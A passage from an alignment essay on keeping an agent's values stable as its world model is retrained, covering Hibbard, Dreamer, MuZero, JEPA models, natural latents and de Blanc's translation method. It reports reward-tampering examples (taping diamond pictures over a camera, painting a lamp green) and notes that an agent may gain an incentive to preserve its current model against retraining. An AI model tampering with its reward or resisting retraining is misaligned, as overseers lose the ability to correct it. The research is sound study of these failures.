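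The same reasoning solves the problem of the painted lamp in the food store. When values were computed from lamp predictions, painting the lamp green raised the store's value to 1.4. If the value of 1 is attached to the model's variable for sound food, painting the lamp doesn't raise the store's value, because an agent that knows it painted the lamp learns nothing about the food from seeing green.

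This protection depends on the model's accuracy. An agent that has only noticed that the lamp is always green after painting might wrongly infer that painting makes food sound, and would then paint at every opportunity. Hibbard also points out that an agent in a deterministic world loses the incentive to keep observing once its model is accurate.

### When the description does not fit the model

Hibbard admits that the description may match several variables in the learned model, or none. He treats the description as a prior assumption about the environment, and thinks human designers will usually know enough to make a good one. For an agent in the physical world, the description might consist of text, images and recordings that identify a particular person, whose health the agent then values. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. Hibbard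 also accepts that the match may change as learning continues.

That last concession matters most for fixed values. If a retrained model of the food store adds a hidden variable for the thermostat setting because it helps predict spoilage, "the variable that is not observed" fits both the food and the thermostat. A fuller description, such as "the hidden variable that makes green lamps more likely", may still fit both, because a cold store keeps food sound. Hibbard leaves the matching algorithm open, so his proposal removes a reason to tamper but doesn't explain how to keep the utility function matched to the right variable.

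Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can get reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information the function receives. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares at a time, and it can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The most rewarding plan is to cover the whole view with pictures and then walk to the goal area.

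One remedy, credited to Hibbard, is to base the agent's reward on its beliefs. This can work in the diamond world because the agent's view starts out accurate and the agent can later clear the pictures away. Training a model to predict future observations therefore favors keeping track of the real diamonds.

The same paper identifies a weakness, which is that retraining can change how a model represents the same belief. One model may represent 90% confidence in a condition as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function computed from these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. This is the same label swap as in the food store example. An agent that takes future model changes into account may have an incentive to keep its current model, or to make sure that the reward function changes with it. An agent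 that plans as if it will always use its current model has no such incentive, but it also does nothing to stop retraining from reversing its values. A designer who wants both learning and fixed values therefore has reason to avoid both kinds of agent.

### States trained to reconstruct observations

Hibbard's model had three variables that a person could name. A modern world model has a state of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and what they represent depends on the training objective.

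The Dreamer line of agents builds its state from two parts. A memory h summarises the past, and a random component z adds information from the current observation. The memory may be a recurrent network, a transformer or a structured state-space model, as the designs compared in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes out the loss, which for one time step is

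−log p(o | h, z) − log p(r | h, z) + KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)]

The first term penalises a state from which the network cannot reconstruct the observation o. The second does the same for the reward r. The third measures the gap between the z inferred with the current observation and the z predicted from memory alone. This term forces the memory to keep useful information about the past, because the other two could rely on the current observation.

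Training a world model to reconstruct images makes its states keep whatever helps to redraw the image, whether or not anyone values it. This is consistent with the earlier test in which DreamerV3's states still reflected the photographed room behind a robot arm. The states can also omit small things that matter. A lamp that covers 10 pixels of a 4,096-pixel image is about 0.2% of the picture, so blurring it adds little to the training loss unless the reward term also depends on the lamp.

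Values enter through the reward predictor, a small network (or "head") that takes the state as input. In the versions of Dreamer that *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares, the losses that train the policy and the value function do not alter the world model. Some of the newest versions also drop reconstruction. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's next output, R2-Dreamer aligns the state with the encoder's current output, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts a continuous internal representation of the next observation. These agents do not have to reconstruct irrelevant visual details, but their objectives do not guarantee that the state keeps the details that the values depend on.

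Dreamer 4 separates the parts more strictly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a network to compress and reconstruct video, then freeze it and train a transformer to predict the compressed frames. They then add tokens that carry the task and feed the reward head. These tokens receive information from the rest of the model but send none back, so the current task does not directly influence the model's predictions about the world. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent was the first to do it after training only on recorded play.

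This one-way arrangement seems sensible for fixed values, since a change of task need not alter the description of the world. However, it doesn't protect the reward head, because further training of the transformer can still change the head's inputs.

### States trained only for decisions

MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, keeps much less information in its internal state than a model that reconstructs its observations. It encodes observations into that state, then predicts how the state changes under a sequence of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training makes the rewards, policies and values computed from the predicted states match their targets, and that the model never has to generate the next image.

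*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as a model that preserves the quantities needed for control but may lose the detail needed for reconstruction. This model has the same circularity as grouping states by their rewards, and the added problem that one of its training targets, the value function, changes with the dynamics. If the cooling in the food store fails, training has to change the internal states, or the heads that read them, even though the designer's values are the same.

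In practice MuZero does not fully achieve even its narrow aim. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of how far the model's values depart from the true ones. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that trained models are not equivalent in value. Their errors grew quickly with the length of the prediction, even for MuZero's own policy, and the models were poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies. Fixed values have to hold when the agent's policy changes, but such a model's evaluations are likely to become less reliable when that happens.

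### States trained to predict themselves

Joint-embedding models predict their own future representations. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes them as having "no decoder and no reward model". LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next 192 from the recent ones and the action. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a term that pushes the numbers towards a spherical Gaussian distribution. This second term prevents the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, which would make prediction trivial.

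This objective keeps what is predictable and what helps to spread the images out. Maes and colleagues tested the trained model on a task in which an agent pushes a block. A nonlinear probe (a small network trained to read a quantity from the internal state) recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.999 and its angle with 0.990. On a robot task, images decoded from the states preserved the overall scene but did not fully preserve the gripper's angle. The model's measured surprise rose clearly when objects jumped to new places, but not reliably when they changed colour. This suggests that a lamp turning from green to red might change the state only slightly.

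Without a reward model, the designer states a goal as an image. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the encoded goal image:

cost = ‖predicted state − goal state‖²

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) plans robot movements in the same way but with a slightly different distance, and it replans after each action. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up this approach, training the predictor on data from several kinds of robot while keeping the encoder frozen. The state representation therefore stays fixed while the dynamics model improves.

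Rotating all of LeWorldModel's states, and adjusting the predictor to match, changes neither term of its loss. A utility function on one of the 192 numbers in a state would therefore depend on the training run. Rotation preserves distances, so the distance from a state to a freshly encoded goal image would stay the same.

However, a goal image is a poor statement of values under partial observability. These models encode the goal from a single frame, which leaves out anything the camera cannot see. An image of the store with a green lamp specifies the lamp but not the food, so an agent could reach that goal by painting the lamp green. Hibbard's way of avoiding tampering depends on a hidden variable that the goal image leaves out.

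One remedy is to train the model to represent chosen physical quantities. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) trains states to match recorded positions and movements, and trains them so that the action taken between two states can be inferred from them. The model reached 87% success on the robot cube task, and adding the physical data improved results on all four tasks tested. But someone has to decide in advance which quantities matter and record them. Another line of work, mentioned in *VJEPA* (2026), trains the distances between states to approximate a value function. That makes planning easier but ties the state to the current dynamics, as in MuZero.

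### Beliefs inside trained networks

If a network's internal state included a belief about each hidden condition, a simple readout of that state could apply Hibbard's proposal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such beliefs in transformers trained only to predict the next symbol (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

They generated the symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief is a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible beliefs form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the ideal belief, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an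 artefact of the fitting.

In theory, we should expect a linear map. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, just as the chance of a green lamp was 0.3 + 0.5b.

A second experiment used a process in which many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). This is promising for values, because two situations can give the same next-symbol prediction and still differ in what the designer cares about. However, the beliefs were spread over several layers and were no longer intact in the last one, so a value head in its usual place on the last layer would have missed part of them. *Constrained belief updates explain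 geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that intermediate layers can contain a different pattern, which the network then uses to build the beliefs.

Later work studied more realistic systems. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered one language model's writing with a hidden variable that had eight states arranged in a ring, then trained a second model on the text. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief from the second model.

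In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, without training them, prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden processes, most of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also overwrote the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the inserted beliefs were suitable, and much worse when they were unrelated. So the models use this information to make predictions.

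These results make it plausible that trained networks contain something to which values could attach, but they do not show how to attach them. The researchers wrote the hidden processes themselves, so they knew the correct belief at every step and could fit a probe to it. Nobody has the correct beliefs for every step in a kitchen or an economy. The probe also serves the same purpose as Hibbard's description, since it determines which direction in the network counts as "sound", and a new network needs a new probe.

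### Accurate models that plan badly

A planning agent must also evaluate states that its model predicts but no observation has yet confirmed. A value head trained on encoded observations may assign the wrong values to these states, even if the model's average error is low.

In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why some accurate models plan badly. They suspected that the internal states did not show clearly enough what each action had changed. To test this, they froze a model and measured how well a probe could identify an action from the states before and after it. They used separate probes for real transitions, in which the second state comes from an actual observation, and for predicted ones. They also tested each probe on the other kind.

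Among models for the cube task, low prediction error had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with planning success, while the ability to recover actions from real transitions had a correlation of 0.81. A score based mainly on that ability correctly ranked 83% of all pairs of models and 99% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points.

They then changed the training of LeWorldModel to make actions easier to recover, either from real transitions or from predicted ones:

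| Task | Original | Trained on real transitions | Trained on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| Pushing a block | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 84% | 78% |

The first two tasks leave little room for improvement, so the cube is the most informative. Training on predicted transitions made actions very easy to recover from the model's own predictions, but a probe trained on those predictions often failed on real transitions. The predictor had learned to encode actions in a way that real transitions did not share. A utility function could fail similarly, assigning the right values to observed states but the wrong ones to predicted states.

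Predicted states can be far from the true ones. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the distance between them in a robot model as 3.4 after one model step, which covers five video frames, and 6.1 after two. The average distance between any two states was only about 7.4, so predictions further ahead gave little information about which state the robot would be in. The method's success rate was 90.7% when it used predicted transitions to train only the policy. When it also used them to train the value function, success fell to 30.7%, with large differences between runs.

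### Inside or outside the world model

In the work described so far, the values are in a head or cost function that is separate from the world model and takes input from it. Agent foundations researchers disagree about whether values should be represented this way. They often use "value function" for whatever scores plans, which obscures the difference between the standard for judging plans and expected future reward.

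Those who place the value function outside the world model argue that some part of an agent must drive its decisions directly, so that the agent acts whenever that part gives a high score. They cite AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, and suggest that the human brain has a similar arrangement, with the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a deeper region. An adult's world model may include a representation of the adult's own values, but that representation is distinct from the values themselves.

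Those who place values inside the world model start from the fact that people can distinguish reward from value. Someone may predict that heroin would produce intense reward and still not want it. They propose that the mind learns a model of where its reward comes from, and that values are a latent variable in that model. The model can then represent heroin as something that triggers the reward without being valuable, much as Hibbard's agent can represent a delusion box. Opponents reply that a value function separate from the world model is also compatible with not wanting heroin.

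The strongest objection to the inside view was also a problem for Hibbard's proposal. If one latent is to be labelled as the value function, something has to choose the right one, and the model may not contain a suitable latent. Defenders concede that they don't have a full answer, but their best guess is that the part of the mind that models values has a lot of built-in structure, which makes it more rigid than the rest, and that it can still evaluate whatever the rest of the model contains. They also concede that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so estimated values cannot directly drive behaviour.

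A value function outside the world model keeps its own parameters when the model changes, but the states it receives may no longer mean what they did. If value is instead one of the model's latents, it can be relearned with the others and should stay consistent with them, but new evidence can then revise the values too. Suppose such an agent revises its estimate of the value of stale food from 1 to 0.6. Under the test used here, its evaluation of the same situation has changed, even if the true value was 0.6 all along and only the estimate improved. Fixed values would have to come from the built-in structure or the source of the reward, not from the latent alone.

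### When the model moves beneath a trained head

Dreamer and MuZero compute values with heads that read the model's internal state, so a fixed head can become wrong when later training changes how states are encoded. Suppose an encoder places fresh food at (1, 0) and spoiled food at (0, 1), and a value head reads the first number, correctly giving 1 and 0. If further training rotates the states by 30 degrees, fresh food moves to (0.87, 0.50) and spoiled food to (−0.50, 0.87), so the unchanged head gives 0.87 and −0.50. After a rotation of 180 degrees, it gives −1 and 0, so spoiled food scores higher. The model can predict equally well throughout, so its prediction error would not reveal the problem.

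Direct measurements of this drift are scarce, and one of the clearest comes from language models. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains a function that adjusts a language model's reward, using internal representations of the prompt and the response. The representations can come from a frozen copy of the model or from the model as it trains. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the function's output was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing model. The final model's win rate on a standard comparison was 90.8% with the frozen copy and 87.1% with the changing model.

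The paper also shows that if the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, drift can change its output by at most L times the distance that the representation has moved. That distance may grow roughly with the square root of training time, as in diffusion, so four times as much training would roughly double it. A smoother value head is therefore safer, but no head that distinguishes good states from bad ones is safe from unlimited drift.

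Agent builders already guard against the problem. *VIGOR* (2026) uses one encoder for its dynamics, value networks and planner, and warns that drift in the encoder spreads through multi-step predictions. It adds a loss that keeps the encoder's output for heavily altered images close to its output for lightly altered ones. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) trains its value function on a fixed copy of the encoder and replaces the copy every 250 steps. Hafner and colleagues freeze Dreamer 4's transformer while they train its policy and value heads. They found that training the whole transformer helped slightly, but only if they kept applying the dynamics and reward losses to preserve the model's dynamics and reward predictions.

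All of these methods aim to stabilize training, and the evidence that they work is better performance, not unchanged verdicts. Replacing the copy every 250 steps gives the value function time to adapt to the new states. That is acceptable for a value function but not for the values themselves. A reward head could adapt only with new examples of rewarded situations, as with learned bisimulation distances.

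Permanently freezing the encoder avoids drift but prevents refinement. If the encoder maps fresh and stale food to the same state, no later training of the head can separate them. A designer could run the old encoder alongside a new one to preserve the old evaluations. But the old encoder can't process data from a new sensor, and its evaluations can't reflect distinctions that only the new model makes. To let the whole model change freely, the designer would need variables that can be found again in any model good enough to replace it.

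## Values on variables that any adequate model must contain

If every adequate model of a system had to contain a certain variable, a designer could define values on that variable and let the rest of the model change. It isn't obvious that such variables exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that theories can make the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. The two models of the food store that swap "sound" and "spoiled" are a mild example. Factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, is a harder one. Peeters (2026) explains in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factors remain indeterminate even if we know how many there are and have fixed their rotation.

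Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables avoid this problem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions but may contain different latents, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. The two models could also belong to one agent before and after retraining. If the old latent is g(z), where z is the new latent, then a utility function U on the old latent carries over to the new one as U(g(z)).

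### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the food store has two lamps that respond to the food in the same way but make independent errors. Call their readings X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties that a latent Λ can have:

- Λ is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The condition of the food is a mediator here. The lamps tend to agree, but to someone who already knows that the food is sound, one lamp gives no further information about the other.
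- Λ is redundant if each part determines it alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which any small patch of the bike reveals.

A natural latent has both properties.

The approximate versions use entropy. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once B is known. It is 0 if B determines A, and 1 if A is a fair coin flip unrelated to B. The redundancy error for each part is H(Λ | Xᵢ). The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the average information, in bits, that one part still provides about the other once Λ is known.

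With one reading per lamp and even odds, the food's condition has a mediation error of 0 but a redundancy error of 0.81 bits, so it is far from being a natural latent. If each lamp gives fifty readings and the food cannot spoil during them, the redundancy error falls below 0.001 bits, and the food's condition is very nearly a natural latent over the two sets of readings.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

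Let Λ be any mediator and Λ′ any redundant variable. If we fix Λ at one value, X₁ and X₂ become independent, and so do f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that also keep track of approximation errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof using entropies. In the approximate case, the errors add up:

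H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and can differ only in the labels of their values.

### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose the old and new models agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between them. If the old latent is natural, it is a function of any such mediator, including the new latent.

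Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no such guarantee is possible if the old latent is a mediator but not redundant. The new model might use X₁ as its latent. X₁ counts as a mediator because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. The old latent is then a function of the new one only if X₁ alone determines the old latent. The new model might instead use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine the old latent too. These two requirements together define redundancy.

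The converse needs the assumption that the old latent is a mediator. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that a constant is a function of every latent, so it would satisfy the guarantee without containing any information. The converse also depends on knowing nothing else about the new model. Few world models use raw lamp readings as their only latent, and a designer who could rule out such models might need only a weaker condition than redundancy.

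The theorem handles several earlier problems. If retraining swaps the labels of "sound" and "spoiled", g swaps them back. If the new model has two copies of "sound", or divides sound food into fresh and stale, g maps both to the old "sound", so both keep its value of 1.

Natural latents are also connected to the predictive states discussed earlier. Suppose an agent observes its world but does not act on it. Let X₁ be everything it has observed so far and X₂ everything it will observe. A memory that keeps all the information in X₁ that helps predict X₂ is then a mediator between them. Any variable that can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone must be a function of that memory, whether the memory is a belief state or the internal state of a network.

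### Coins, gases and slow variables

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and computes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant because both batches usually have the same one.

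The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to 0.5. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in doubt for about 0.06 of the possible biases, where the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit. That suggests an average of 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. If we count this error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, we can count the error only once, which reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

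If a designer assigns 1 to a majority of heads and 0 to a majority of tails, we can turn these bits into errors in value. The best guess at a variable with two values is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy. A new model that contained only the bias would therefore give a different verdict at most 2.9% of the time. (The median itself is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, we expect about 900 in the second, not just a majority.)

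A bound on the average error in bits gives little protection against losing rare events. An accident that happens one time in 10,000 contributes only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, so a translation with a guaranteed error below 0.01 bits could omit the accident completely.

Temperature is a more physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth argues in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, a yearly research update, that this holds for every observer, however intelligent. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only the energy, the number of particles and the volume are useful for prediction. A designer who defines values in terms of temperature can therefore expect even much better models of the gas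 to include it.

A third example, which suits values meant to last, uses a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while everything else gets scrambled, that component is approximately natural between the starting and ending states.

Suppose a weekly delivery replaces all the food in the food store, while the cooling switches between working and broken with probability 0.001 per week. If the cooling is equally likely to be working or broken at the start, knowing the store's state a week later leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about which it was. The cooling is therefore almost natural across weeks, but the condition of today's food is not.

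The result depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose the store has lamps and odour sensors, and we compare all the lamp readings with all the odour readings instead of one week with the next. With enough readings, the food's condition in each week becomes a natural latent. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on such a division, but the division is already part of an ontology. A new model that divides the world differently may have no counterparts to X₁ and X₂, so the theorem assumes some of the stability that a designer wants from it.

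### When predictions change

The requirement that the two models make the same predictions is awkward for a learning agent, which usually replaces a model to predict better. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that models with similar predictions need not have similar natural latents.

In their counterexample, a million random bits enter a channel and a million bits come out. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. The other agent reverses these probabilities. The full million bits are a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty because the input and output share no information. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

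But only about 50 bits of evidence separate the two agents. If the second agent saw the first 50 bits of output match the input, it would consider copying as likely as not. Ordinary learning could therefore create or destroy the variable a designer had used to define the values.

Some commenters doubted that this is a flaw. A brief report of one clever experiment can change how researchers divide up a whole subject, so perhaps a small amount of evidence should be able to change an agent's latents. On this view, the latents that carry the values may disappear. Another commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart, each with its own latents, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture. This second reply is more helpful for fixed values, because the agent could keep applying the old values within the copying hypothesis, and their weight in its decisions would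 fall gradually as that hypothesis became less probable.

Wentworth and Lorell also proposed a repair that builds the latent by resampling, drawing a new value for each part given all the others. In the counterexample, the two latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but by only about 100 bits in what each value implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for latents of this kind, though it gets worse as the number of parts grows. In the discussion of their 2025 paper, they acknowledged that the theorems are still not always robust when predictions agree only approximately, but said that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of learning that considers every computer program, avoids the problem.

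### The cost of noise

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why, using two older measures of shared information. Gács and Körner measured the most information that two observers can each extract from their own data and be certain to agree on. Wyner measured the least information needed to explain all the correlation between the two sets of data. An exact natural latent exists only when these two amounts are equal.

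The slightest noise usually makes the two measures differ. If two observers hold identical copies of a random bit, they share 1 bit by either measure. If a fresh random bit replaces the second copy one time in a hundred, the copies still have 0.955 bits of information in common, but the observers can no longer extract any of it with certainty. Any value of one copy can now occur with any value of the other, so a variable that both copies determine must be constant. Likewise, the condition of the food in the store is never exactly redundant, because fifty green readings are possible, though very unlikely, even if the food has spoiled.

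*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a latent can get. It uses a more lenient redundancy error, which counts only what the second part adds to what the first reveals about the latent. For any latent over two parts, the two redundancy errors add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The first two terms measure how much more the latent contains than the parts have in common, and the last is the mediation error. If the parts are two noisy measurements with a joint Gaussian distribution, the redundancy error per part under an exact mediator approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers the larger of the two kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit at best.

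A difference of half a bit of information about a continuous quantity can be harmless. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles the sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance always adds half a bit, even when the estimate is already accurate to six decimal places. At that accuracy, the extra half bit would hardly change the value of a smooth utility function, though it might change the value of one that jumps at a precise threshold.

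Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem also does not cover the die example. The theorem is about latents that are natural under their strict, deterministic definition. The die's exact bias has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of rolls determines them all, so its redundancy error under that definition is infinite. The bias is natural only under their more lenient, stochastic definition. In 2025 they thought they had proved that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one, but *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural* now carries a note that one step of the proof was invalid.

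*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) closed the gap with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. It proves that for any two parts with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Commenters soon reduced the factor to 96 and proved that it can't be lower than 1.948. With a factor of 1,771, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 1.8 bits, a bound that is useless for a variable with only two values. With a factor of 96, the bound falls to 0.1 bits.

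### Facts recorded in one place

Suppose a customer buys a meal from the store, eats it alone, enjoys it and never mentions it. Let X₁ be the customer's brain and X₂ everything outside it. If the enjoyment leaves no trace in X₂, it is not redundant. A mediator doesn't need to include it either, because it doesn't contribute to the link between X₁ and X₂. A new model could predict both parts perfectly and treat the enjoyment as random variation within the brain. Values defined on the enjoyment would then have no guaranteed counterpart in the new model's latent.

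Dividing the brain into regions may help, since an experience can leave traces in several of them. The agent then has to predict those regions as well, which is much harder than predicting what customers buy. An event that left no trace anywhere gets no guarantee under any division. A commenter on *Natural Latents* identified this as the remaining challenge, because people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. (The pointers problem is the related question of what, in the world or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables that people's values are about.)

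A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* raised a related objection, that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built and may not be natural for an AI. The theorem partly answers this. If an agent predicts many people's reactions to jokes, and its latents explain why those reactions are correlated, the latents must contain whatever all the reactions reveal. That might be enough to recover which jokes people find funny. It would not necessarily include what amusement feels like, and it would not tell the agent how people would want their sense of humour to develop.

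### Finding the variable in another model

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that g exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to" which natural latents. An agent that changes its model must likewise figure out which of its internal variables refer to which natural latents.

Redundancy makes this easier because the old latent can be calculated from the observations. In the food store, an agent could take many sets of fifty readings, use the old rule to classify each set as sound or spoiled, and record the new model's internal state each time. With enough examples, it could learn which new states correspond to "sound". But it would learn nothing about states missing from the examples, and in a large network g might be a complicated function of thousands of numbers. Wentworth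 concedes in *The Plan* that natural latents establish what information a model needs to pass around, but reveal much less about how the model represents it.

A designer may not know which natural latents exist. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* proposes resampling as a general way to calculate them. For our lamps, we would draw new readings for each lamp from their probabilities given the other lamp's readings. The new readings preserve what the lamps have in common and replace the rest with noise. In principle this works for any probability distribution, but it requires the full distribution over all the parts, which nobody can write down for a kitchen.

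Attempts to find natural latents in trained networks have been disappointing so far. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor that changed natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. They hoped these latents would match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. Wentworth reports in the 2024 edition of *The Plan* that it "did not work very well" and calls the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from it. An earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits had about as much success, though it aimed only to move anything in the image in a natural way.

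These failures do not count against the theorem, since the project deliberately used the easiest and crudest method at every step. Wentworth and Lorell are also encouraged by evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar internal states. But nobody can yet take a new world model, locate the variable that corresponds to "sound food" in an old one, and show that the error is small enough for values to depend on that variable. Until someone can, an agent that replaces its model needs some other rule for translating its values.

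## Translating values each time the model changes

If an agent could work out what its old values imply for the states of each new model, it could replace all its internal states, and no carrier would have to survive every change of model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, devised such a translation rule for a simple class of models. One of his motivating examples is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc considers defining utility on the agent's readings instead, since these stay the same when the model changes, but rejects this because designers care about the environment and an agent may manipulate its readings.

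### De Blanc's method

In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and another matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations stay the same when the model changes. We mark the old model with 0 and the new one with 1.

The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic, for example sending a new state to one old state with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.7. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

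To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other:

- ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Translating a new state into the old model, taking action x there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking x in the new model.
- φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ, which is the same condition in the other direction.
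- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀, so that translated states predict the same observations.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and large when the approximation gives a low probability to something likely. He adds up the divergences over all states and actions and searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total. (The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which must be a slip, because the matrices then have the wrong sizes to multiply.)

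The method doesn't use the states' names, so it corrects the earlier label swap. If retraining makes state 2 the one that behaves like sound food, the map that sends state 2 to the old "sound" has a total mismatch of 0, and state 2 inherits the value of 1.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs was:

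| New cell | Old cell it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand cell is therefore worth 1 and the others 0, which agrees with intuition. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

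The goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, a value nobody chose, as with frozen food earlier.

De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc" and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. He also reports that the search found several local optima, so different runs can translate the same values differently. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the two models use time steps of different lengths.

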